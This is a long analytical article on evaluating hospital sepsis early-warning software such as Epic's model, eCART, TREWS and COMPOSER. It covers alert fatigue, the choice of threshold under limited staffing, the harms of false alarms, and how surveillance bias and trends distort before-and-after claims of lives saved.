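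Part of the increase came from a change in who was in the hospital. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, and the number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the 953 daily alerts from before the pandemic would have come from 14 percent of the remaining patients. The other six or so percentage points reflect a rise in the number of alerts, from 953 a day to 1,363.

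The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The extra alerts may often have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and antibiotics do not treat a virus. Any benefit Michigan had measured in 2019 would therefore have been a poor guide to the benefit in spring 2020, even though the software was the same.

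Even three alerts a day can be a burden. A clinician told MedCity News that warnings appearing "2 to 3 times a day" caused nurses "moral distress" because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient. One of these patients had a rapidly worsening lung disease, which explained the fast pulse and shortness of breath that triggered the alerts.

### Alert fatigue and the 13 percent figure

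Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alerts after many false ones. Mirugwe writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, and cites Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. That article compares six scores for general deterioration at Yale New Haven Health. The Epic Sepsis Model is not among them, and the main text does not contain the 13 percent figure.

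The figure does appear in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), which summarizes a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven and a co-author of the article. Johnson reported that the Epic model had issued more than 140,000 alerts across the health system in the first ten months of 2023, about 460 a day, and that staff had acknowledged 13 percent of them. AgileMD, which Edelson co-founded, sells eCART, the competing tool that Yale New Haven adopted.

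The 13 percent figure may well be right, but a vendor's summary of a talk is weak evidence for it, and the summary does not define "acknowledged". A nurse who went to the bedside without clicking on the alert might count as having ignored it, and one who clicked only to clear the screen might count as having responded. AgileMD contrasts the 13 percent with a response of over 90 percent for eCART, but the two numbers measure different things. The eCART figure is the share of high-scoring patients for whom nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were.

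A low response rate is also weak evidence of fatigue. If 13 percent of alerts were true, as at Michigan, staff who could spot the true ones at a glance would respond to 13 percent and miss none that mattered. Evidence of fatigue has to show that people respond less as they see more alerts. Doctors at two academic medical centers overrode 83.3 percent of drug-allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013, according to the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. This is some evidence of fatigue, but the warnings themselves may have changed over those nine years. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes more direct evidence from Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as they received more alerts per patient encounter.

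Hospitals have had similar trouble with sepsis alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where clinicians had disengaged from an earlier tool after too many false positives. The hospital chose a threshold for the replacement that was meant to prevent alert fatigue, and ended up with a sensitivity of 76 percent, just short of its 80 percent target. This trade was sensible if clinicians would have ignored a more sensitive alert.

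### What gets staff to respond

Silencing repeat alerts is the simplest remedy. In a children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, alerts fired more than twice as often as staff wanted, frequently after staff had recognized the sepsis. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15 percent of them. An alert also kept returning until the nurse completed a form exactly as the software required. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats for hospitals that use version 2. But a muting test by Tuttle and colleagues illustrated the danger. They point out that early false alarms are common in patients who develop sepsis later, so muting often turns off alerts for the patients who most need a second one.

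A more precise model reduces the alert load without this risk. In the Yale New Haven data, Edelson and colleagues set thresholds that gave eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index similar sensitivity. eCART flagged 20 percent of patients and the Epic index flagged 33 percent, and each identified more than 80 percent of those who deteriorated. Over 362,926 hospital stays, eCART gave staff 47,710 fewer patients to check. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, flagged 32 percent and caught slightly more deteriorations than either.

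Hospitals can also assign alerts to dedicated staff, as Duke did with its rapid response nurses. A 28-site health system describes a similar role for "virtual" nurses in a case study for HIMSS (2024), a health-technology association. These nurses may screen patients for sepsis, review charts, order treatment and prompt communication with the patient's clinicians. The health system wrote the case study for an award, so its praise for virtual nursing is not independent evidence that the nurses improved the response to alerts. Any comparison with a cheaper tool should also include the cost of dedicated staff.

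Alerts do not have to interrupt anyone. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that a trial at MetroHealth used relatively unobtrusive alerts and a team of pharmacists and physicians who worked with them. Because the hospital combined the two, its experience cannot show how much the unobtrusive display contributed.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how clinicians come to trust an early-warning system. The researchers interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. They note that staff typically respond to 6 to 45 percent of alerts from such systems. Across five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the 31,591 TREWS alerts,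 and for 53 percent within an hour.

None of those interviewed fully understood how the model worked, and most did not mind. They trusted it because they had watched it on their own patients, heard colleagues recommend it and had contact with the developers, who adjusted it at their request. The most important adjustment was probably to make the hospital's version wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that physicians could verify the warning at the bedside. This made the alerts more believable but shortened the lead time that is supposed to make early warning valuable.

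TREWS alerts were also correct more often than most. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated, about three times the share of true alerts from version 2 of Epic's model at Michigan, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. This precision alone could explain much of the high response to TREWS alerts, and Henry and colleagues acknowledge that staff this receptive may not be typical. An evaluation also records only a clinician's opinion, and clinicians judged that the patient did not have sepsis in most of the alerts they evaluated.

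Clinicians who read a computer's advice can make better or worse decisions than the advice recommends. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians written cases that called for a decision about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose a treatment that experts rated as optimal 56 percent of the time. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 32 percent of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment that was similar but better, apparently because the advice made them think again.

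Without advice, physicians chose optimally 47 percent of the time, and the nine-point difference was not statistically significant. With advice, they moved toward the recommended treatment about as much when it was bad as when it was good. The experiment tested treatment advice in written cases, so it is weak evidence of how a busy nurse handles an alert. But it is a reason not to predict a system's effect on care from the accuracy of its output.

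### When there are not enough staff

Staff can also see only a limited number of patients. Suppose a nurse can check 10 patients in a shift. At a low threshold, the model flags 40 patients, 8 of whom have sepsis. If the nurse checks them in no particular order, she will reach 2 of the 8 on average. At a higher threshold, the model flags only 10 patients, 4 of whom have sepsis, and the nurse can check them all. She then reaches twice as many patients with sepsis, even though the model's sensitivity has halved.

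Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, worked this problem out mathematically and applied the result to records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. They simulated a workflow the hospitals were considering, in which a physician assistant covers about 200 patients per shift and can check only some of them. On a clinician's advice, they assumed that an alert raises a patient's chance of being put forward for a check from 10 percent to 60 percent. When more patients are put forward than the assistant can see, the simulation selects at random which of them get a check.

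The researchers compared version 2 of Epic's model, which had an AUROC of 0.826, with a model they had trained on the hospitals' own records, which had an AUROC of 0.806. Each ran at its best threshold. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model led to checks on 13 percent more patients with sepsis on average, and up to 22.8 percent more, despite its lower AUROC.

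This is because AUROC measures how well a model ranks all patients. It rises if a model ranks a patient with sepsis 90th instead of 150th, even though nobody will check either one. With so little capacity, the best policy was to flag only the top 5 to 10 percent of patients. The local model put more patients with sepsis in that group, even though it ranked the rest less well.

The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. With fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20 or 40 percent of patients regardless of staffing, staff reached up to 40 percent fewer patients with sepsis than with the best threshold. A hospital would need about 67 percent more staff capacity to make up a 40 percent loss.

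These results come from a simulation with some generous assumptions. It assumes that every check leads to timely treatment, and it gives patients without an alert the same 10 percent chance of being put forward whether or not they have sepsis, whereas real colleagues call more often about patients who look ill. Random selection is also a simplification, but when Chan and colleagues let the assistant see the highest-scoring patients first, fixed thresholds still lost up to half of the achievable benefit at low capacity. The exact percentages may not carry over to a real ward, but the argument about the top of the ranking does not depend on them. A hospital short of staff may gain more by changing its threshold than by buying a model with a higher AUROC.

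### The costs that a benefit claim should subtract

Unneeded antibiotics are the best-studied harm, although most of the evidence concerns sepsis protocols in general rather than early-warning models. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 review of such protocols, found only three papers that reported adverse outcomes. Seminari and colleagues found no change in resistant infections or in *C. difficile*, a severe bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. Peltan and colleagues found that the odds of receiving antibiotics rose by 8 percent among all emergency patients, with no increase in *C. difficile* or other antibiotic-related harm. Flack and colleagues found that the share of patients with multidrug-resistant organisms rose from 0.35 to 0.72 percent after a campaign for earlier antibiotics.

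By contrast, one study of the Epic model itself found lower antibiotic use than expected. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared antibiotic use before and after a health system made the scores visible to clinicians in August 2024. Afterward, 43.5 percent of patients received antibiotics, compared with the 47.0 percent predicted from earlier patients. Recorded sepsis also fell, so the later patients may have had fewer infections. The result offers some reassurance that the alerts did not cause a surge in prescribing, but it is weak evidence that they reduced prescribing.

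Unneeded tests are easy to count, but hospitals may record them as successes. In the health system that reported to HIMSS, the alert for very high-risk patients came with a lactate test already selected. To decline it, a clinician had to choose a button reading "Cancelling order, disregard protocol." This design will raise the number of tests whether or not patients need them, so a higher testing rate is not a benefit by itself.

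An increase in intensive-care transfers is also hard to interpret. Edelson and colleagues cite a study of an earlier version of eCART in which transfers became earlier and more frequent, and take this as a sign that clinicians improved care. Some of the additional transfers may have saved lives, but others may have used scarce beds for patients who would have recovered on the ward, and a count of transfers cannot distinguish between them.

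The least visible effect of false alarms is that they take attention away from other patients. Edelson and colleagues warn that they could divert nurses and critical care beds from people who need them more. Researchers have counted alerts and modeled the limits on staff time, but none of the studies described here measured what happened to patients whose nurse left them to answer a false alarm. Any harm to those patients would be spread across falls, late medicines and other diagnoses that nobody would connect with a sepsis alert.

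Staff may also watch patients less closely if the model has not flagged them. Several clinicians told Henry and colleagues they worried that other staff would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one claimed to have seen it happen. At 60 percent sensitivity, four in ten patients with sepsis never set off an alert, so even a small loss of vigilance could matter. Some clinicians also feared that regulators would use such systems to enforce standard treatment against a doctor's judgment.

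Rare harms from false alarms can cancel a small benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the alerts prevented an expected 0.4 deaths and produced 96 false alarms. If one false alarm in 240 led to a death, through a drug reaction, a resistant infection or neglect of another patient, the alerts would save no lives overall. A rate of one in 1,000 would remove about a quarter of the benefit. The increase in resistant organisms that Flack and colleagues found was about one additional patient in 270. Most people who carry such organisms do not die of them, but a study would have to follow many thousands of patients to rule out harms this rare.

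## Before-and-after comparisons and how they go wrong

Hospitals usually judge an early-warning system by comparing death rates before and after its launch. One English hospital used a before-and-after comparison to report 64 lives potentially saved in a year, and another reported that septic shock in patients under 45 had fallen from 60 percent to 7.7 percent. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* that nobody had adjusted these figures for existing trends or for differences between the patients.

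### What a fall in deaths can contain

A before-and-after comparison uses earlier patients to estimate what would have happened to later ones without the system. The difference between the two death rates then has several parts:

observed fall = true effect + trend + season + case mix + other changes in care + regression to the mean + changed diagnosis + chance

A term is positive if it lowers the death rate after the launch and negative if it raises it. The terms overlap, since winter brings different patients as well as crowded wards, so nobody can measure each one exactly. But a hospital that credits its software with the whole fall assumes that all the other terms add up to zero.

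A before-and-after comparison can make a trend that was already under way look like an effect of the system. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied patients with serious infections at four NHS trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals in England. At one of them, Trust B, 6.0 percent of these patients died before the trust introduced a digital sepsis alert in May 2016, and 5.2 percent died afterward. The odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) fell by about 14 percent. But they had already been falling by almost 4 percent a year, and the midpoints of the two periods were about three and a half years apart, so the trend alone would have lowered the odds by roughly 12 percent. After adjusting for the trend and for differences between the patients, the researchers found no significant effect of the alert.

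Sepsis is deadlier in winter. At the three trusts that introduced screening tools, the odds of death were 10 to 17 percent higher for winter admissions. A hospital that compared a winter without its software to a summer with it could find an apparent benefit of that size even if the software did nothing.

Case mix is the ages of a hospital's patients, the illnesses they have and how severe those illnesses are. A hospital that launched its alerts in late 2020 might have compared patients treated after the launch with the unusually sick patients of the first COVID-19 wave. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

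Hospitals often make other changes to care when they introduce the software. They train their staff before the launch, and many revise their treatment protocols or hire more nurses. If only the training saves lives, the software will still look effective in a before-and-after comparison. English hospitals also had financial incentives to improve sepsis screening in the years when many of them introduced digital alerts.

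Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a hospital averages 150 sepsis deaths a year, has 172 in a bad year, and buys an early-warning model in response. If deaths return to 150 the next year, they will have fallen by 13 percent even if nothing about the hospital has changed.

Deaths can fall by a surprisingly large amount through chance alone. If a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and each has a 15 percent risk of death, it should expect 150 deaths, but the total will typically change by about 16 from one year to the next. A system with no effect would therefore seem to prevent 15 or more deaths about one time in six. Hospitals are also more likely to announce such a fall than a rise.

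*Sepsis electronic surveillance and clinical outcomes* shows how much results can vary in a small study. After an emergency department introduced an electronic alert, staff identified 178 cases of severe sepsis or septic shock, about 20 a month. The estimated risk of death was nearly four times as high in September as in April. In the first two months after the launch, which the researchers treated as a transition, the risk was 26 percent higher than before, although this could easily have been chance. In the next six months it was 36 percent lower than before the launch (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 57 percent). The reduction might be real, but the data are also compatible with almost no benefit.

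### More diagnoses and a lower death rate

The remaining term, changed diagnosis, matters especially for sepsis alerts because they are meant to make staff look for sepsis. Surveillance bias occurs when outcomes appear to improve because a new tool leads staff to diagnose more, and milder, cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 1,000 patients with sepsis in the year before it launches its alerts, and 150 of them die. The next year, staff diagnose another 1,000 patients who are just as ill, plus 200 with mild sepsis whom they would previously have recorded as having only pneumonia or a urinary infection. Four of these 200 die, as they would have without the alerts.

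| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cases | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Deaths among diagnosed cases | 150 | 154 |
| Death rate | 15% | 12.8% |

The death rate has fallen by 14 percent in relative terms, even though nobody has been saved. At the old rate, 180 of the 1,200 patients would have died, so the hospital could claim to have saved 26 lives. Adjusting for age and other illnesses wouldn't correct the error if the additional patients were similar in those respects but had milder infections.

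The 2025 study by Honeyford and colleagues found something close to this in the English records. The number of patients with a sepsis diagnosis rose when trusts introduced screening tools, and rose again when national rules for recording sepsis changed. The number of deaths among these patients also rose, but the share who died fell.

The researchers therefore based their main analysis on a longer list of bacterial infections serious enough to justify admission, rather than on sepsis diagnoses. An alert should have less influence on whether a patient receives one of the diagnoses on that list. A hospital can go further and count deaths among all admitted patients, so that the diagnosis does not affect who is counted.

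A real benefit is harder to see in a broader group. If a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and 400 die, preventing 15 sepsis deaths lowers overall mortality only from 2.00 to 1.93 percent, and chance alone typically moves the number of deaths by about 20.

Changes in which patients are diagnosed with sepsis can also hide a benefit. If alerts lead staff to treat some patients early enough to prevent organ failure, those patients never count as sepsis cases. The remaining cases will be sicker on average, so their death rate may rise even though the alerts are working.

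### Comparing deaths with a forecast

A more sophisticated study uses the earlier data to forecast how many patients would have died without the system, and compares that forecast with the actual deaths. The best-known example is a study of COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) examined 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health, 5,065 from the 23 months before the launch in December 2022 and 1,152 from the five months after it. They estimated that COMPOSER had reduced deaths by 17 percent, or 22 deaths in five months.

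Their forecast came from a Bayesian structural time-series model, which in simplified form is

yₜ = μₜ + βxₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the share of patients with sepsis who died in month t, and μₜ is an underlying level that can drift from month to month. xₜ stands for measured influences such as age, COVID-19 infection, season and the number of emergency visits, β contains their estimated effects, and εₜ is random noise. The researchers fitted the model to the months before the launch, then used the later patients' characteristics to predict how many would have died without COMPOSER.

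| | Share of patients with sepsis who died |
|---|---|
| Before the launch | 10.3% |
| Forecast for the months after it, without COMPOSER | 11.4% |
| Actual result after the launch | 9.5% |

The actual death rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce with this number of patients. The claimed benefit is 1.9 points because the model predicted that the rate would otherwise have risen. More than half of the claimed benefit therefore comes from that prediction.

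The forecast may still be right. The months after the launch ran from December to April, when sepsis is usually deadlier, so a simple comparison with the previous two years would have been biased against COMPOSER. But the forecasting model's estimates of the effects of season, trend and several patient characteristics were based on only 23 monthly results, and the earlier winters fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

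A time-series model can correct for a steady trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and measured changes in the patients, but not for something else that changed in December 2022 or for unmeasured changes in who received a diagnosis. Outcomes from a similar hospital without COMPOSER could have helped account for changes that affected both hospitals, but UC San Diego's two emergency departments both adopted the system. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison from the same period, and say that no other quality-improvement program took place during that time.

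Surveillance bias could explain the raw fall in the death rate. The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day afterward, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. At the earlier rates, the departments would have seen about 1,042 patients with sepsis in the later period, and 107 of them would have died. They actually saw 1,152. If the additional 110 were mild cases with a 2 percent risk of death, about 109 of the 1,152 patients would have died, or 9.5 percent, which matches the observed rate.

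Some evidence counts against the surveillance explanation. Patients' median lactate level and degree of organ dysfunction were the same in both periods, and the definition of sepsis required at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, which would exclude many doubtful cases. Winter may also have brought more real sepsis. But medians can stay the same when only a tenth of the patients are new, so the surveillance explanation remains possible.

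The changes in care also seem small for a result of 22 lives saved. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 82.8 to 84.6 percent, or about 21 additional patients. Even if all 21 would have died without timely treatment and survived because of it, that would not quite account for 22 lives. The true effect could be larger than this calculation allows, because other patients may have received antibiotics sooner within the permitted time, and more patients in shock received the recommended fluids.

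The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, or about 3 to 40 deaths prevented. That interval does not account for the possibility that the statistical model omitted something important. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. This might reflect a real difference between them or just chance, since splitting the patients by hospital makes each result less precise.

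The claim that a digital alert in Northwest London reduced deaths by 14 percent also depends on a forecast. The figure matches the result for Trust C in a 2025 study by Honeyford and colleagues, who used an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the years before a launch, extends it, and tests whether deaths departed from it afterward. Among patients with serious infections at Trust C, the raw death rate fell only from 5.0 to 4.8 percent. The estimated effect was larger mainly because deaths had been rising before the alert, and the forecast was that they would have kept rising without it. The article's text gives a 14 percent reduction in the odds of death, but its table of adjusted results implies 17 percent.

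Trust C introduced its alert in April 2017, the same month that national guidance on recording sepsis changed. The average number of patients on the broader list of infections rose from about 1,400 a month before the alert to about 2,600 a month afterward, and their median age fell from 55 to 49. The researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses, but they acknowledge that changes in recording may have brought less severely ill patients into the group.

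Using the same method, the researchers estimated that the odds of death rose by 27 percent after Trust D introduced an electronic record without a sepsis alert. They attribute this rise mainly to changes in recording. If they are right, such changes can produce a false effect larger than the one reported for Trust C.

As a check, the researchers also looked at patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, whom a sepsis alert should not help. Deaths in this group did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against a general improvement in hospital care. But this check cannot detect the most worrying bias, a change in how staff record infections, because that would not affect patients with bleeding.

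ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from a publicly funded research collaboration, misstates the evidence it repeats. It reports a 14 percent relative reduction in mortality among "patients flagged by the alert" across the region's hospitals. The 14 percent is a reduction in the odds of death among all patients with serious infections at one trust, whether or not an alert flagged them. Of the three trusts that introduced screening tools, only that one had a significant reduction after full adjustment. The summary also reports that patients were 35 percent more likely to receive antibiotics within an hour. That figure matches one from an earlier London study, described by Chief Healthcare Executive, which used a different design with silent alerts in its control group.

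### Who is being compared

Two large studies from 2026 reported fewer deaths after hospitals began using Epic's models. Both avoided the simplest form of surveillance bias because neither limited its analysis to patients diagnosed with sepsis. Their main weakness is that the earlier and later patients may have differed.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* covered 101,138 hospital encounters in one health system. The researchers trained statistical models on 86,884 encounters from June 2023 to August 20, 2024, when clinicians could not see the sepsis scores. They then used the models to predict what would have happened in 14,254 later encounters if the scores had stayed hidden. The predicted death rate was 1.82 percent, and the actual rate was 1.21 percent. Prolonged stays were predicted in 7.95 percent of encounters and occurred in 5.56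 percent. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected.

The difference in deaths is implausibly large for a sepsis alert. It is about 87 deaths in four months, or a third of all expected deaths in the hospital, including those from cancer, strokes and heart disease. COMPOSER's estimated benefit was half as large in relative terms and applied only to patients with sepsis.

The period with visible scores ran from August 21 to December 26, 2024, so it missed the worst of the winter, while the earlier period included the whole previous winter. A fairer comparison would use the same weeks of 2023, which fall within the earlier period. Encounters also dropped from about 195 a day to 111. A drop that large suggests that the later group contained different kinds of patients, or that the researchers' data captured them differently.

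Recorded sepsis and antibiotic use fell along with deaths and long stays. Early treatment could in principle prevent some infections from becoming sepsis, but a healthier group of patients would explain all four changes more simply. The statistical models can correct only for differences between patients that appear in the health record.

The other study evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, announced that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients had fallen from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and that the "risk-adjusted odds" of death were 18 percent lower. The comparison group were high-risk patients treated at the same hospitals before the system went live. According to HIT Consultant (2026), patients counted as high-risk if they scored above 60, and after the launch a score above 60 also sent an alert to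 the rapid response team's phones.

When deaths are this common, an 18 percent reduction in the odds of death means a smaller percentage reduction in deaths. It would lower the death rate from 23.1 percent to about 19.8 percent, a relative fall of 14 percent. In the raw figures, the odds of death were 24 percent lower, so adjusting for differences between the patients removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. Differences that the researchers could not measure might account for more of it.

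When patients are chosen by their score, doctors cannot add anyone to the group by recording a diagnosis, which is an important advantage. But the score depends on vital signs, laboratory tests and nursing assessments. If training led nurses to check patients more often, more patients may have crossed the threshold at some point, including some who were only briefly unwell. This would lower the death rate in much the same way as diagnosing milder cases of sepsis.

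When the hospitals began validating the index in February 2023, their health system was also still installing Epic's electronic record system, a process due to finish in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A new record system can change both how staff work and which measurements go into the score.

After the launch, rapid response teams visited high-risk patients in 37.5 percent of hospital stays, up from 25.3 percent. For every 100 stays, about 12 more included a visit, and there were 3.3 fewer deaths after adjustment. If the additional visits produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. Earlier visits to other patients may also have helped, so the benefit could still be substantial, but there is reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

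RWJBarnabas Health's chief medical information officer said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The 18 percent is therefore an estimate for the whole program, not for the software alone.

### The precedent of rapid response teams

Researchers have faced this problem before. In the 1990s, Australian hospitals began setting up medical emergency teams, an early form of rapid response team, which any staff member could call when a patient deteriorated. Several hospitals then reported fewer deaths.

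*A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (Bellomo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2003) compared four months before a teaching hospital in Melbourne introduced its team with four months afterward. Cardiac arrests fell from 63 to 22 and deaths fell 26 percent, from 302 to 222, while the number of admissions hardly changed.

The earlier period ran from May to August, in the Australian winter, and the later one from November to February, in summer. To check for a seasonal effect, the researchers obtained figures for the summer two years before the launch, when 275 patients had died. Compared with that summer, deaths fell by 53 instead of 80, so season could account for about a third of the original drop. The researchers noted that deaths in the earlier winter and summer did not differ significantly, which means chance could explain the gap between them, but season could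 explain it too.

The team's visits also could not fully explain the fall in deaths. Staff called the team 99 times during the later period, and 24 of the patients died afterward. Even if each of the other 75 calls had saved a different patient, that would be fewer than the 80 by which deaths fell. Bellomo and colleagues suggested that the new system had also made staff more aware of warning signs, and that a year of education before the launch might have improved care. They could not tell how much each contributed.

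Australian researchers then ran a randomized trial, MERIT, which assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to continue as usual (MERIT study investigators, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Over six months, it occurred in 5.31 per 1,000 hospital admissions at hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 at the others, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

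But outcomes in the two groups combined had improved since the start of the study. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* reports that cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions and unexpected deaths from 1.63 to 1.11. A before-and-after comparison of all 23 hospitals would have shown a 32 percent fall in the rate of unexpected deaths, even though nearly half of the hospitals had not introduced a team. The hospitals without a team ended at 1.18 unexpected deaths per 1,000 admissions, well below the combined starting rate.

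The teams may still have had a modest benefit that MERIT did not detect. Hospital staff called them for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The investigators also noted that the trial may have been too small or too short, and that cardiac arrest teams at the control hospitals often did similar work. But without the control hospitals, the investigators would probably have credited the teams with a large improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

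More before-and-after studies would not have solved the problem. If the studies share a bias, pooling them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. This is a reason to be cautious about pooled results such as the 19 percent lower risk of death in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, to the extent that they rest on such comparisons.

### When a before-and-after comparison persuades

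Before-and-after studies are cheap because hospitals already keep the necessary records, and they can include every patient instead of only those who agree to join a trial. They also test the system as a particular hospital uses it, with its own staff and patients. A trial elsewhere may be more rigorous but less relevant to a hospital with different staffing or a different alert threshold.

Randomization can also be difficult. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned study at four Oxford hospitals. Each ward had to switch from paper to software all at once, and the order of the wards depended on practical and safety concerns. The researchers still rejected a simple before-and-after comparison, which a Cochrane group that sets standards for health services research "strongly" discourages.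 They planned instead to compare wards as the software was introduced in stages.

A before-and-after result can still be convincing if other influences on the outcome are too small to explain it. Suppose that every month for three years, between 12 and 15 percent of a hospital's patients with serious infections died. The rate dropped to 8 percent in the month the software went live and stayed there for the next two years. If the number and severity of infections did not change, and the hospital introduced nothing else at the time, the drop would be hard to explain without the software. The case would be stronger if deaths rose again whenever the software was out of service for a long period.

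None of the studies described here comes close to meeting this standard. The effects they report are about the same size as ordinary seasonal differences, changes in recording, or the improvement that MERIT found across its hospitals. Some of the systems may well have saved lives, but these comparisons cannot distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

Before-and-after comparisons are more reliable for changes in what staff do. The number of emergency calls or the time to antibiotics can change as soon as a hospital launches a system, and the software affects these measures more directly. In MERIT, hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others, so researchers who found a sharp rise in calls in a before-and-after study would have been right to attribute it to the teams. For the same reason, the increase in rapid response visits at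 RWJBarnabas is more credible than the estimated reduction in deaths.

Before-and-after data can therefore be most useful when they show no improvement. If patients with sepsis receive antibiotics no sooner after a launch than before, and staff respond to deterioration no more often, the hospital has little reason to believe its alerts are saving lives. The hospital can learn this from a few months of its own records, long before it could detect a difference in deaths.

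## Comparing patients whose alerts were answered with patients whose alerts were not

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of a before-and-after comparison by studying only patients treated after the launch and comparing those whose alerts got a prompt response with those whose alerts did not. The best-known example concerns TREWS, the sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its developers published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022.

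TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before antibiotic treatment began. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, and 14.6 percent of this group died in hospital. Among the other 2,657 patients, 19.2 percent died in hospital. Adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were narrowed the difference from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 5.1).

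The study's abstract gives the relative reduction as 18.7 percent, which matches a separate analysis of how soon patients received antibiotics. The results for confirmed alerts give 18.2 percent. The difference is too small to affect the argument, but it explains why people cite both figures.

The researchers chose this design partly because it avoids surveillance bias. The patients in both groups came from the same hospitals and the same period, and TREWS had flagged all of them. A mild winter or a new billing rule should therefore have affected both groups about equally.

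Patients with confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Among patients whom the software had also marked as high-risk, the adjusted difference in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points (0.8 to 8.3). These results are consistent with a real benefit, but they add little independent support because a single hidden difference between the two groups could produce all of them. The difference in deaths could be larger among high-risk patients because treatment can save more lives where more people would otherwise die, but a bias that changes the death rate by a given percentage would also produce a larger absolute difference where the death rate is higher.

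### How the researchers chose the patients

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on the same system, describes the selection in more detail. Of 469,419 hospital encounters, 9,805 met the study's definition of sepsis, and TREWS flagged 8,033 of those. The treatment analysis included only patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and who received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. That left 3,775, fewer than half of the flagged patients with sepsis.

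Excluding patients who already had antibiotics makes sense, because an alert could hardly have sped up their treatment. The other conditions are more of a problem because they depend on what happened after the alert. The researchers identified sepsis in retrospect, using a rule based on organ dysfunction and orders that indicate a suspected infection. A clinician who confirms an alert is likely to place such orders.

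Suppose two patients have the same mild infection and the same slightly abnormal kidney test. One doctor confirms the alert and orders cultures and antibiotics, while the other dismisses it and orders nothing. Both patients recover. The first counts as a sepsis case and the second doesn't, so the confirmed group gains a survivor and the comparison group loses one. A form of surveillance bias can therefore affect the comparison even when all the patients come from the same period.

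Selection can also hide a benefit, as it can in a before-and-after comparison, because a patient may never be counted as a sepsis case if early treatment prevents organ failure. Nobody can tell from the published death rates which of these effects was larger.

### Who gets a prompt confirmation

A clinician confirms a TREWS alert by opening it and recording a judgment that the patient has sepsis. The alert appears as an icon in the patient list and does not interrupt anyone. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may therefore open the alert to record a diagnosis that the software did not prompt.

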